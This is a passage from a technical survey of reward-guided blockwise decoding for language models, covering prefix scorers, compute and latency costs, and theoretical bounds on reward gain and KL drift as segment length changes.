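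In 2025, Zhou and colleagues reported that Q♯ had higher accuracy and less drift than controlled decoding on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A scorer with 1 billion parameters was enough to improve a base model with 70 billion. The two methods did about equally well on a path-finding puzzle where ordinary pretraining teaches the model a faulty shortcut. Q♯ changes the target, the loss and the training data together, so its advantage on GSM8K can't be credited to the soft value alone.

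### Likelihood ratios

A model tuned towards high reward can also act as a scorer. Rearranging the expression for q_β(s) gives

β · log( q_β(s) / p(s) ) = V_β(s) − V_β(x)

The last term is the soft value of the prompt alone, which is the same for every candidate. So if the tuned model matched q_β exactly, the log-ratio of its probability to the untuned model's would rank prefixes by soft value. A prefix's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so it can be computed wherever the response is cut.

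*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) builds a process reward model in this way, writing the reward for a complete response as a log-likelihood ratio and training the tuned model only on final outcomes. In its experiments on MATH, a set of competition problems, these models outperformed the baselines, and adding step labels from an existing dataset did not improve them further. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) presents GenARM as a solution to the problem of scoring fragments. GenARM also uses an autoregressive reward model, which gives guidance at every token.

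Anyone with a tuned version of the base model could sample from it directly, so the ratio is more useful when the tuned model is small. A small tuned model and its untuned original can score candidates from a much larger base model. The ratio then estimates values for the small model's continuations rather than the large model's, so the transfer problem applies again. In practice, tuning also only approximates q_β, and errors in the token ratios add up over a long prefix.

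### Completing the response before scoring

Rollouts avoid scoring fragments. The program uses the base model to complete each candidate m times, scores the complete responses with the reward model and averages the scores. This average is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's mean value under the base model. To estimate the soft value instead, the program averages exp(r/β), takes the logarithm and multiplies by β, but this estimate tends to be too low when there are few rollouts.

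A small number of rollouts gives a noisy ranking. Suppose two candidates lead to success 70% and 60% of the time. With four rollouts each and ties broken at random, the weaker candidate ranks higher about 39% of the time. With 100 rollouts each, this falls to about 7%.

Rollouts also require a lot of computation. For a response of 256 tokens with blocks of 32 and K = 4, blockwise selection generates 1,024 tokens. Four rollouts per candidate raise that to 15,360, enough for 60 complete responses under ordinary best-of-n. Each rollout produces a complete response, so it makes sense to keep the best one in case the final guided response is worse.

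A decoding procedure can reject some unfinished candidates without predicting how they will end. Hariri and colleagues call a check on a partial response *sound for rejection* if failing it means that no continuation can succeed. For example, if a reply must contain at most 50 words, a candidate that reaches 51 has already failed. Only sound checks make discarding a prefix completely safe. Learned scorers generally don't guarantee this, and once the procedure has discarded every prefix that leads to a correct answer, later computation cannot recover one.

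### Choosing a scorer

| Scorer | What it estimates | Preparation | Work per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | Quality as a finished reply | None | One pass |
| Reward model retrained on prefixes | Human preference between responses with different openings | Further training on existing comparisons | One pass |
| CD-FUDGE or CD-Q | Mean final reward | Training on scored responses | One pass |
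| Q♯ | Distribution of final rewards, hence soft value | Repeated sampling and training | One pass |
| Likelihood ratio | Soft value, up to a constant | A tuned model | One pass through the tuned model, plus untuned probabilities |
| Rollouts | Mean or soft value | None | m completions and m reward scores |

An ordinary reward model is the natural first choice for a team that already has one and wants long segments, because long fragments resemble complete responses more closely than short ones do. Shorter segments strengthen the case for a scorer trained on prefixes. The published comparisons do not settle which training method is best. In 2024, Rashid and colleagues found that CD-FUDGE did worse than an ordinary reward model on Reddit summaries, with an average reward of 0.32 against 1.57, but they guided generation one token at a time and did not test blocks.

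Testing the scorer directly on the intended task is more informative. The test takes prefixes from guided runs, draws K candidates of the planned length for each, and completes every candidate perhaps 100 times. The average reward of each candidate's completions then shows how often the scorer ranks the best candidate first and how much expected reward its mistakes lose. Hariri and colleagues note that, for pruning, the order of competing prefixes often matters more than whether their scores are accurate overall. A scorer that is accurate overall can therefore still fail if it cannot distinguish between candidates from the same prefix.

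## How to count generated tokens, scorer calls and waiting time

Block length hardly changes how much text the base model generates, but it determines how often the scorer runs. Take a response of T tokens in b = T/M blocks. In each round the base model writes K candidates of M tokens and the scorer evaluates each candidate once, so the totals are

generated tokens = K × M × b = K × T

scorer calls = K × b = K × T / M

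For a response of 128 tokens, this gives:

| Block length M | Rounds | Generated tokens, K = 20 | Scorer calls, K = 20 | Generated tokens, K = 4 | Scorer calls, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 2,560 | 2,560 | 512 | 512 |
| 16 | 8 | 2,560 | 160 | 512 | 32 |
| 32 | 4 | 2,560 | 80 | 512 | 16 |
| 128 | 1 | 2,560 | 20 | 512 | 4 |

In every row, the user receives 128 tokens and the procedure discards the other tokens it generates. Shorter blocks reduce the number of tokens generated only if they reach the same reward with fewer candidates (a smaller K), as Mudgal and colleagues reported.

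Real counts differ slightly from the formulas. When T is not a multiple of M, the number of rounds goes up to the next whole number, and the losing candidates in the last round may run on after the winner has ended. A 100-token response with M = 16 and K = 4 takes seven rounds and up to 448 generated tokens, instead of the formula's 400. However, all K candidates in a round draw their first token from the same distribution, which the base model needs to compute only once. For a 128-token response with M = 1, the base model therefore makes 128 forward passes (runs of the network) for any K. With M = 16 and K = 4, sharing the first distribution only reduces the token computations from 512 to 488.

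Scoring only part of the text reduces both generated tokens and scorer calls. The search method in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) scores candidates after one step, discards the weak ones and extends the rest for several steps before scoring again. A blockwise version with K = 4 could choose the best of four 16-token candidates, then add a single 16-token continuation without scoring it. A 128-token response would then need 320 generated tokens and 16 scorer calls instead of 512 and 32, but only half of the text would be selected by score.

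### How much text the scorer reads

Scorer calls vary in size. With M = 16, a call in the first round covers 16 response tokens and a call in the eighth covers 128. A scorer that starts from the beginning each time reads j × M response tokens per candidate in round j, which adds up to

K × M × (1 + 2 + … + b) = K × M × b(b + 1)/2

For K = 4, M = 16 and T = 128, the total is 2,304 tokens.

A *key–value cache* avoids most of this work by storing the intermediate results that a transformer computes for each token and needs again when it processes later ones. After each round, the program keeps only the winning candidate's cache, so in the next round the scorer reads only the M new tokens of each candidate. The total falls to K × T, or 512 tokens.

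Reprocessing the prompt can take far more compute than reprocessing the response. For a prompt of P tokens, a scorer without a cache processes an extra K × b × P tokens, while one with a cache processes the prompt once. The next table uses K = 4, T = 128 and P = 500.

| Block length M | Response tokens, no cache | Response and prompt, no cache | Response and prompt, with cache |
|---|---|---|---|
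| 1 | 33,024 | 289,024 | 1,012 |
| 16 | 2,304 | 18,304 | 1,012 |
| 32 | 1,280 | 9,280 | 1,012 |
| 128 | 512 | 2,512 | 1,012 |

A scorer can reuse its cache only if it processes text from left to right and the earlier tokens stay the same. If a block ends in the middle of a word, the scorer may tokenise that word differently once the rest arrives. If it does, the program has to recompute the last few tokens. Some reward models need an end marker after the response, and the program must remove that marker from the cache before it adds the next block.

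The same problem occurs with the base model if the program sends each candidate to a server as a new request. Without a cache, the server reprocesses the prompt and the accepted text every time, which comes to 17,792 tokens in the example with M = 16. Prefix caching, a feature of serving programs such as vLLM, lets the server reuse its computation for text that several requests share. *KVBoost* (2026) notes that vLLM's prefix caching can avoid more recomputation on longer inputs, where the shared text makes up a larger fraction of the prompt.

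Token totals still don't measure computation exactly, because the arithmetic per token grows roughly in proportion to the size of the network. Son and colleagues used scorers built on GPT-2, which are smaller than their base model. Mathematical reasoning systems sometimes pair a 3-billion-parameter base model with a 7-billion-parameter scorer, so scoring a token takes more computation than generating one.

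Scoring tokens is also much faster than generating them, because the scorer can process all the tokens of a finished candidate at once, while the base model has to generate them one after another. Scoring 2,304 tokens may therefore take less time than generating 512.

### Latency and streaming

Suppose that the base model extends all K candidates in parallel, taking t_g seconds for each token position, and that scoring one round takes t_s seconds. Then

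time to first text = M × t_g + t_s

time to complete response = T × t_g + b × t_s

With 25 milliseconds per token position and 50 milliseconds per scoring round, a 128-token response takes:

| Block length M | Time to first text | Time to complete response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 s | 9.60 s |
| 16 | 0.45 s | 3.60 s |
| 32 | 0.85 s | 3.40 s |
| 128 | 3.25 s | 3.25 s |

With blocks of 16 tokens, the complete response takes 11% longer than with best-of-n, but the first words appear seven times sooner. This head start grows with the length of the response. For a 2,000-token essay, the first block still appears after 0.45 seconds, while best-of-n shows nothing for about 50 seconds. With one-token blocks, scoring takes two-thirds of the total time.

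Streaming works because the procedure never revises a block that it has accepted. The soft-selection variant that keeps several partial responses can release only the text that all of them share. A service that checks each complete response before showing it cannot stream.

### Parallel candidates and memory

Generating K candidates in parallel takes much less than K times as long as generating one. To produce a token, the processor has to fetch the model's weights and the cache from memory, but one fetch of the weights serves every candidate. For 16-bit numbers, *REFRAG* (2025) puts the data moved at 2 bytes per parameter plus 4 × width × layers bytes of cache for each token in each sequence.

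Llama-7b, a 2023 model with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, has about 14 GB of weights and needs about 0.5 MB of cache per token. With a 500-token prompt and a 128-token response, one candidate uses 0.3 GB of cache and 20 separate candidates use 6.6 GB. On this estimate, the last generation step takes only about 1.4 times as long for 20 candidates as for one. The estimate leaves out arithmetic, which becomes the bottleneck in large batches. A server already full of other users' requests has no spare capacity for extra candidates, so the time they add there is closer to proportional to their number.

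Candidates can share one copy of the cache for their common prefix. The largest number of tokens in memory at any time is then

P + (T − M) + K × M

For K = 20, best-of-n needs to cache 3,060 tokens, which takes 1.6 GB. Blockwise sampling with 16-token blocks needs to cache 932 tokens, which takes 0.5 GB. A scorer of the same size that keeps its own cache roughly doubles both figures. Many newer models need less cache per token because several of their attention heads share keys and values.

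Memory matters most for long reasoning. *ReasonAlloc* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. With a full cache, the card could hold four responses of 8,000 tokens but only two of 16,000. Best-of-16 at the longer length would therefore need eight successive batches. Blockwise selection would need room for one long prefix and 16 short candidates.

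Son and colleagues measured the combined effect on one A100 processor, with 16 candidates and blocks of 16 tokens. Ordinary sampling took 0.32 seconds per 100 tokens, best-of-16 took 1.0 and blockwise selection took 3.14. Sixteen parallel candidates took about three times as long as one, and dividing the response into blocks roughly tripled the time again. Mudgal and colleagues, by contrast, claim that blockwise selection and best-of-n have similar throughput at equal K. The extra time over best-of-16 comes to about 0.34 seconds per block, which seems long for scorers based on GPT-2. Restarting generation in each round may account for part of it. Son and colleagues' own method also adjusts the weights of the objectives at every block, which added less than 5% to the time.

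### The pause at each block boundary

In the simplest implementation, generation pauses while the scorer runs. *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025) found that token-level search and cascade reward sampling were much slower per token than ordinary decoding, partly because generation and scoring could not run in parallel.

*STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) measured how much pausing to score fixed-length segments slows generation. The method scores one candidate segment at a time and redraws it if the score is too low. The test ran 64 requests together on one A6000 graphics card, and the whole batch stopped for scoring at each segment boundary. Ordinary sampling produced 210 tokens per second across the batch. Guidance reduced this to 195 with 30-token segments and 185 with 15-token segments.

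These figures fit the latency formula well. Each boundary added about 0.7 seconds with 30-token segments and about 0.6 seconds with 15-token segments, including the time for any redrawn text. Because the pause per boundary was almost constant, halving the segment length nearly doubled the total delay.

The slowdown would probably be larger in normal use. Generation was slow in this test, at about 0.3 seconds per token position, because Quamar and colleagues used the general-purpose Transformers library instead of dedicated serving software. If generation ran five times faster and scoring stayed the same, the pauses for scoring would take up about 40% of the time with 15-token segments instead of 12%. Segments of uneven length add further delay because the batch has to wait for the longest one. Guidance also barely changed quality in this test, with a win rate against ordinary sampling of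 51.2% for 15-token segments, where 50% means no difference.

### Why the number of calls does not predict time

In 2024, Li and colleagues compared several methods on prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using llama-7b with a limit of 128 tokens per response. TreeBoN is a tree search over segments of fixed length, and cascade reward sampling accepts or rejects one segment at a time. The last column shows the reported time divided by the total number of calls.

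| Method | Base model calls per response | Reward model calls per response | Minutes per 100 responses | Milliseconds per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 | 55 |
| Token-level search | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 | 27 |
| TreeBoN | 856 | 45 | 96.2 | 64 |
| Cascade reward sampling | 833 | 39 | 75.8 | 52 |

A call here is one forward pass. A base model call produces one token, while a reward model call scores a whole text, whether it has 5 tokens or 128. Best-of-20 therefore takes 20 × 128 = 2,560 base model calls and 20 reward model calls. Token-level search scores the 40 most likely tokens at each of 128 positions, which takes 5,120 reward model calls. The tokenwise method of Mudgal and colleagues would need only 128, because one pass of their scorer gives values for the entire vocabulary.

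Li and colleagues add reward model calls to base model calls because the two models are about the same size. But token-level search makes twice as many calls as best-of-20 in nearly the same time. One likely reason is that the program can score 40 candidate tokens together but must generate the tokens of a response one after another.

Waiting time also depends on the size of the scorer. When Li and colleagues replaced the reward model with one of 3 billion parameters, token-level search made the same number of calls but took 134 minutes per 100 responses instead of 238.7. The prompts also affect waiting time. On BeaverTails, a set of safety questions, token-level search made 5.9 times as many calls as cascade reward sampling and took 2.4 times as long. On HelpSteer, a set of general requests, it made 4.7 times as many calls but took 2.9 times as long. Longer prompts would have this effect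 if the reward model reprocessed them at every call.

The timings are also noisy. Two settings of cascade reward sampling averaged 688.5 and 689.4 calls per response, with almost the same mix of base model and reward model calls, but one run took 58 minutes and the other 76. This difference of about 31% is larger than the difference between methods, since TreeBoN took about 27% longer than cascade reward sampling.

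This comparison may overstate the time best-of-20 needs. Li and colleagues tested rejection sampling on whole responses, which draws one response after another until it accepts one. It made almost the same number of calls as best-of-20 and took 224.3 minutes, so best-of-20 seems to have gained nothing from parallel generation. Run in parallel, its 20 candidates would need 128 generation steps. That would take about 14 seconds per response even at 110 milliseconds per step, twice the measured time per call, compared with 45 seconds for cascade reward sampling. Sequential methods still do less total work, which matters on a busy server, but they may not give a single user a faster answer.

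Call counts are even harder to compare with later methods. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) uses a small draft model to propose tokens, and the large model can check several of them in one pass. With OPT-6.7B, the method needed 115 calls and 7.8 seconds per response and was 2.9 times as fast as best-of-n.

### Measurements on serving software

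Modern serving software admits new requests as old ones finish, stores the cache in small pages and reuses shared prefixes. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving*, Jeong, Jeon and colleagues (2026) built a system with these features and tested stepwise search on mathematics problems. The search keeps the best few partial solutions after each reasoning step and branches from them. When the system ran one problem at a time, the median share of running time that candidates spent waiting for others to finish ranged from about 20% to 55%, and it was higher on harder problems. Fixed-length blocks avoid most of this waiting because candidates reach the boundary together, but they still have to wait for scoring.

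One way to reduce waiting is to let a candidate that finishes early start its next step before the scores of the others arrive. This works well when the server has few requests. In a search with four candidates, however, it raised the average number of active candidates per request from about three to six and made two to three times as many scorer calls. These calls were small and kept interrupting generation. With more than eight simultaneous requests, tokens took longer to arrive than under ordinary stepwise search.

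Jeong and colleagues reduced the extra work by dropping a candidate as soon as enough others had beaten it, computing identical candidates only once and collecting scoring jobs into larger batches. On competition mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter base model and a scorer of the same size, their system's throughput was 2.18 times that of the simple early-start method. Fixed blocks could use the same techniques. Computing identical candidates once would help most with short blocks, which produce the most duplicates.

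None of these measurements compares fixed blocks with best-of-n on modern serving software, but a team can estimate the difference from two timed runs on its own system. If a 128-token response takes 3.6 seconds with M = 16 and 3.4 seconds with M = 32, the four extra pauses add 0.2 seconds, or 50 milliseconds each. The latency formula then gives the time for any other block length, if the scorer keeps its cache and the server load stays about the same.

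## What theory predicts for reward and drift as segments shorten

Dividing a response into shorter blocks adds scorer calls and pauses, and changes which responses users receive. The reward gained from the extra selections depends on the base model and the scorer, but the maximum drift they can cause depends only on K and the number of blocks.

### The drift of one selection

Suppose that scores vary continuously, so that no two candidates tie. Give each candidate a rank v between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that a fresh draw from the base model scores lower. Ordinary draws have ranks spread evenly over that range. All K candidates rank below v with probability v^K, so the winner's rank has density K·v^(K−1). Selection changes the distribution of ranks and nothing else, so the drift is

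c(K) = ∫₀¹ K·v^(K−1) · ln( K·v^(K−1) ) dv = ln K − (K−1)/K

For K = 4 this is 0.64 nats, and for K = 16 it is 1.84.

The formula is an upper bound because text is discrete. A candidate with base probability p occupies a range of ranks of width p. Selection is more likely to pick from the top of that range than the bottom, but every rank in it gives the same text, so this difference has no effect on the output. Several earlier papers treated c(K) as the exact drift of best-of-n before Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only a bound.

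### Adding up the blocks

The chain rule for KL divergence says that the drift of a whole response is the sum of the drifts of its blocks, each averaged over the prefixes that guided generation produces. Each block contributes at most c(K), so for a response of b blocks

KL(q ‖ p) ≤ b × c(K)

If responses vary in length, b becomes the average number of blocks in guided responses. A scorer that favours long answers therefore raises the bound as well. For a response of 128 tokens, the bound in nats is:

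| Block length M | Blocks | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 1.84 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.77 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 14.7 |
| 4 | 32 | 6.2 | 20.4 | 58.7 |
| 1 | 128 | 24.7 | 81.4 | 235 |

Mudgal and colleagues restricted their comparisons to values below 10, citing evidence of significant overfitting beyond that point. By this formula, 16 candidates per block would allow at most five blocks. One-token blocks would exceed the limit even with two candidates, the fewest that allow any selection.

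The formula also accounts for a result from the 2023 test that rewarded long responses, in which blockwise selection with K = 6 reached about the same length and drift as best-of-50. If a response takes three blocks, the bound on drift is 3 × 0.96 = 2.88 nats for K = 6, compared with 2.93 nats for best-of-50. Both reported drifts were calculated from the formula, so the match doesn't show that the true drifts were equal.

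### When candidates coincide

The bound can be far above the true drift for short blocks, because their candidates are often identical. In the earlier example with M = 1 and K = 4, the next token had probability 0.95. Suppose a single alternative has the other 0.05. If the common token scores higher, selection raises its probability to almost 1, and the drift is 0.05 nats. If the rare token scores higher, selection raises its probability to 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19, and the drift is 0.12 nats. The bound is 0.64 nats in both cases. For 128 tokens like this one, the true drift would be about 7 or 15 nats, compared with a bound of 81.

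Beirami and colleagues limit the size of this error. The gap between c(K) and the true drift of one selection is at most

2K(K−1) × (probability that two independent candidates are identical)

With K = 4, the multiplier is 24. If two candidates match once in a thousand pairs, the formula overstates the drift by at most 0.024 nats. For the token with probability 0.95, two candidates match about 90% of the time, and the limit on the overstatement is too large to be useful. Matches quickly become rare as blocks grow. If two draws agreed on each token half the time, independently, 16-token blocks would match about once in 65,000 pairs.

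The formula can be loose even for longer text. When the researchers asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model for the capital of France, only a few complete answers were likely, so the formula was loose even at n ≈ 20.

They also propose an estimate that uses ε, the base model's probability for the selected candidate:

d(ε) = (1−ε)^K · ( ln K + (K−1)·ln(1−ε) − (K−1)/K ) + ( 1 − (1−ε)^K ) · ln( (1 − (1−ε)^K) / ε )

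In the example, the estimate averages 0.05 nats when the common token scores higher and 0.16 when the rare one does. Averaged over many selections, the estimate seems never to fall below the true drift. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support this conjecture, but nobody has proved it. The sampler already computes the log-probabilities needed for ε, and the chain rule justifies adding the estimates for successive blocks.

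Comparisons between block lengths should use an estimate of this kind. The simple formula overstates drift most for the shortest blocks, so it makes them look worse than they are.

### Why long segments need so many candidates

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* makes the clearest theoretical case for short segments. It models a response as m independent symbols drawn from the same distribution. Each symbol has a reward between 0 and 1, with mean μ, and the response's reward is the average of its symbols' rewards. The scorer measures these rewards exactly.

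Long responses rarely differ much in average reward, because good and bad symbols tend to cancel out. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, makes this precise: the probability that a response exceeds μ by at least ε is no more than exp(−2mε²). The probability that any of n responses does so is at most n times as large. For an even chance of success, best-of-n therefore needs at least

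n ≥ ½ · exp( 2mε² )

The required number of samples grows exponentially with the length of the text being judged. The same argument applies to a block of M symbols, with M in place of m.

Selecting each symbol separately avoids this growth. If the rewards are 0 or 1, the best of K symbols has reward 1 with probability 1 − (1−μ)^K. Raising the average by ε takes

K ≥ ln(1−μ−ε) / ln(1−μ)

candidates per symbol, however long the response is.

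Suppose that μ = 0.5, m = 100 and the target is an average reward of 0.7. About four in 100,000 responses reach the target, so best-of-n needs about 17,700 complete responses for an even chance of reaching it. Choosing the better of two candidates for each symbol gives an average reward of 0.75 and reaches the target about 90% of the time. This requires sampling 200 symbols and making 200 scorer calls.

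In this model, tilting each symbol by the right amount gives exactly the same distribution as tilting the whole response, because the exponential of a sum is a product. Shorter segments therefore do not improve the best possible tradeoff between reward and drift, but they do change the number of candidates needed to get close to that distribution.

The paper extends this result to soft best-of-n, but the theorem as printed contains an error. For a single symbol with weight w = exp(r/β), define a = E[w²] / E[w]². For m independent symbols, the paper's general bound on the remaining divergence works out as

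ln( 1 + (a^m − 1)/K )

The printed version has (a−1)^m instead of a^m − 1. Suppose the two symbol values are equally likely under the base model and tilting raises the probability of the better one to 3/4, which gives a = 1.25. With K = 1, soft selection returns a sample from the base model. For ten symbols, the base model's distribution is 1.3 nats from the tilted one, but the printed bound would put it within a millionth of a nat.

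The conclusion still holds after the correction. With K candidates, soft selection can raise the probability of a response by at most a factor of K, so getting within 0.1 nats of a distribution that is D nats from the base model takes at least exp(D − 0.1) candidates. In this example, D grows by 0.13 nats per symbol. For 50 symbols, at least 627 candidates are needed, and the corrected bound guarantees that about 670,000 are enough. For a single symbol, three are enough.

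### What exact scores contribute

Short segments help in this model because the scorer can evaluate each part of the response. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves a matching limit for methods that have the reward of complete responses but no value function. In the worst case, any such method needs a number of reward evaluations proportional to the coverage coefficient, which measures how much weight the target distribution puts on responses that are rare under the base model. A cleverer search over complete responses therefore cannot avoid this limit.

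For example, suppose a response is a string of 20 binary symbols, all such strings are equally likely, and exactly one has reward 1. Random sampling needs about 727,000 complete responses for a 50% chance of finding that string. Choosing the best of ten candidates for each symbol, scored by an exact value function, finds it 98% of the time and takes 200 scorer calls.

In this example, the correct first symbol leads to the rewarded response with probability 1 in 524,288 and the wrong one never does, so an exact scorer would have to distinguish a value of about 0.000002 from zero. A learned scorer with ordinary errors would choose the first several symbols almost at random.

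*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* acknowledges that language models do not produce independent tokens and that real rewards are almost certainly not additive. Analyzing the effect of scorer error requires a different model.

### Gains with a perfect scorer

This calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a response's total reward is the sum of b independent, normally distributed contributions, one from each block. Each has variance 1/b, so the total has a standard deviation of 1 for any b. The base model's average reward is zero.

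For normally distributed rewards, the expected best of N draws exceeds the average by the standard deviation times M_N, the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this identity together with the bound M_N ≤ √(2 ln N). For K = 4, M_K is 1.03. Each selection therefore gains 1.03/√b, and b selections gain

1.03 × √b

Halving the block length makes the candidates for each block less varied in reward, but it doubles the number of selections, so the total reward gain rises by a factor of √2. With eight blocks, the gain is 2.91 standard deviations and the drift is 5.1 nats.

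Whole-response best-of-n needs roughly 330 candidates for the same gain. It generates about 80 times as much text as blockwise selection with K = 4, and its drift of 4.8 nats is 0.3 nats lower. With 32 blocks, the blockwise gain is 5.8, and by the bound on M_N, best-of-n would need more than 20 million candidates to match it.

The Gaussian model fits the length experiment fairly well. It predicts a gain of 2.19 with K = 6 and three blocks, and 2.25 with n = 50 on whole responses. This is weak support for the model, because the experiment rewarded the logarithm of response length and the three-block count is an assumption.

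Tilting a normal reward distribution raises its mean by g standard deviations with g²/2 nats of drift, the least possible. A gain of 2.91 standard deviations therefore requires at least 4.2 nats. In this model, hard selection from 2 to 330 candidates needs about 13% to 21% more drift than the minimum, whether it acts on blocks or on whole responses.

That inefficiency depends on how rewards are distributed. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for continuous rewards, a single best-of-n selection exactly matches the tilted distribution only if the probability of scoring below a given level rises exponentially with that level, up to some maximum reward. In a discrete version with 100 equally likely outputs and n = 10, the divergence between the best-of-n and tilted distributions is about 0.00002 nats.

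Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) show in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that if rewards lie between 0 and R, selecting with the true reward can raise the average reward by at most R × √(KL/2). This limit is half the range at a KL of 0.5 nats. Above 2 nats, it exceeds the whole range and no longer constrains the gain.

### Gains with a noisy scorer

Now suppose each block's score equals its true contribution plus an independent error with standard deviation s. The error is a fixed property of the text, so choosing candidates with favourable errors still causes drift.

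The winning score is on average 1.03 × √(1/b + s²) above the mean. Only a fraction of that excess is real, namely (1/b) / (1/b + s²). Multiplying the two and adding up b blocks gives the true gain:

1.03 / √( 1/b + s² )

With s = 0.5, the scorer error is half the spread of whole-response rewards but larger than the spread of block contributions when b = 8. The last two columns of the table show how many complete responses best-of-n would need to achieve the same true gain with the same scorer error, and the resulting drift.

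| Blocks, K = 4 | Gain, perfect scorer | Gain, s = 0.5 | Drift bound (nats) | Complete responses needed | Their drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.46 | 2.5 | 12 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 2.91 | 1.68 | 5.1 | 21 | 2.1 |
| 32 | 5.82 | 1.94 | 20.4 | 41 | 2.7 |

Shorter blocks still increase the true reward at fixed K, but the increases soon become small. Going from eight blocks to 32 raises the true reward by 0.26 standard deviations and adds up to 15 nats of drift. The gain never exceeds 1.03/s, or 2.06, however many blocks there are.

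With a perfect scorer, blockwise selection and best-of-n drift by similar amounts for the same gain, but with a noisy scorer, blockwise selection drifts more. At s = 0.5, eight blocks cause more than twice as much drift as best-of-21, and 32 blocks cause over seven times as much as best-of-41. Blockwise selection still generates less text, only four responses' worth in every row.

The loss is not visible in the scorer's numbers. With 32 blocks, the scores of the selected blocks add up to a gain of 17.5, nine times the true gain. A team that compared block lengths by these scores alone would always choose the shortest.

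### The quantity that decides

The example assumes that the scorer makes errors of the same size on every block length. A more general formula uses ρ, the correlation between the scores and the true values of candidates that share a prefix. For normally distributed rewards and errors,

true gain = M_K × √b × ρ

With s = 0.5, ρ falls from 0.89 for the whole response to 0.58 for eight blocks and 0.33 for 32 blocks. If errors instead shrank in proportion to the spread among candidates, ρ would stay the same and shorter blocks would keep their full √b advantage.

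At fixed K, halving the block length doubles the number of selections, which multiplies the gain in true reward by √2 if ρ is unchanged. The true reward therefore increases as long as ρ stays above 1/√2, or about 71%, of its previous value. For example, it would rise if ρ fell from 0.6 to 0.5, but drop if ρ fell to 0.4.

A limit on drift leads to a stricter condition. Dividing the square of the gain by the drift bound gives

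(true gain)² / drift = ρ² × M_K² / c(K)

The number of blocks cancels out, and the last factor changes little with K. So in this model, the best block length for a given amount of drift is the one at which the scorer ranks candidates most accurately. Shorter blocks can match longer ones only if ρ does not fall as blocks shorten.

With the same base model and scorer, a team may therefore prefer short blocks if it is limited by how much text it can generate, and long blocks if it is limited by drift. Mudgal and colleagues did find in 2023 that smaller blocks gave worse results per nat of drift, but they used the drift bound, which may have exaggerated the difference.

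The test described earlier, which completes each candidate many times, also provides the data for estimating ρ. For each prefix, the program correlates the candidates' scores with the average rewards of their completions, then averages the correlations across prefixes. Calculating them separately for each prefix keeps differences between prompts from inflating the result.

### Text with memory

Tokens in real text depend on the tokens before them. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend earlier theory for independent tokens to a Markov source, in which the next token depends on a fixed number of previous ones. In their model, the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on two adjacent states.

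When whole-response best-of-n draws n = exp(mδ) responses of m tokens each, its output distribution approaches the one with the highest expected reward for a drift of at most δ nats per token, in the sense that the divergence between the two distributions, divided by m, approaches zero as m grows. This holds even when tokens depend on one another.

The number of candidates still grows exponentially with response length. At δ = 0.05, 128 tokens need about 600 candidates and 1,000 tokens need about 5 × 10²¹. The result also concerns divergence per token, so total divergence may keep growing, provided it grows more slowly than the length.

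Their formula for the optimal distribution shows what blockwise selection needs when text has memory. In the notation used here, the probability of moving from state a to state b is proportional to

p(b | a) × exp( r(a, b)/β ) × h(b)

where h(b) is the expected value of exp(remaining reward/β) if the base model continues from b. Multiplying the logarithm of h(b) by β gives the soft value of the rest of the response. With independent tokens, h is the same for every candidate and cancels out, so scoring the immediate reward is enough. With memory, a token that earns nothing itself may lead to a state where later tokens earn more. A scorer that measures only the quality of the current block will miss this, and the mistake matters more for short blocks because more of the reward lies beyond them.

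The theorem covers responses of fixed length from a source in which any state can eventually follow any other. Modern language models condition each token on thousands of earlier ones, so a single response rarely returns to the same state, and a limit for very long responses may not describe ordinary ones well. Balasundaram and Rameshwar leave other assumptions about memory to future work, along with finite-length results for general discrete distributions. They do not analyse selection by blocks, so the effect of block length when tokens depend on earlier ones remains an open theoretical question.

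### Rewards that depend on the whole text

Many rewards are not sums of separate contributions. In a proof, for example, one false step can make the rest worthless. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) argues that when a single error invalidates the chain, adding up step scores wrongly optimises the expected number of correct steps instead of the probability that all steps are correct.

Maximizing the expected number of correct steps can favor a different continuation than maximizing the chance that every step is correct. Suppose one continuation leads to ten steps, each correct with probability 0.9 independently of the others. On average nine are correct, but all ten are correct only 35% of the time. Another continuation gets all ten right half the time and six right otherwise, for an average of eight. A scorer that adds up correct steps ranks the first continuation higher, while an exact value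 function for the final result ranks the second higher.

Even when rewards add up across blocks, the blocks may not matter equally. Suppose that seven of eight blocks contribute the same amount whatever their content, and the remaining block accounts for all the variation. Selection with K = 4 and a perfect scorer then gains 1.03 standard deviations instead of 2.91. If the scorer ranks candidates in the other seven blocks by irrelevant details, the drift bound is still 5.1 nats. Best-of-4 on whole responses achieves the same gain with a bound of 0.64 nats. A reasoning problem with one decisive choice of method might resemble this case.

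The Gaussian model also assumes that a bad block doesn't affect later ones, but any mistake stays in the prefix. If each selection had an independent 2% chance of accepting a fatal mistake, 85% of eight-block responses would avoid one, compared with only 52% of 32-block responses. The risk per selection might well be lower for shorter blocks, since each contains fewer claims, but it would have to fall in proportion to block length to keep the total risk the same.

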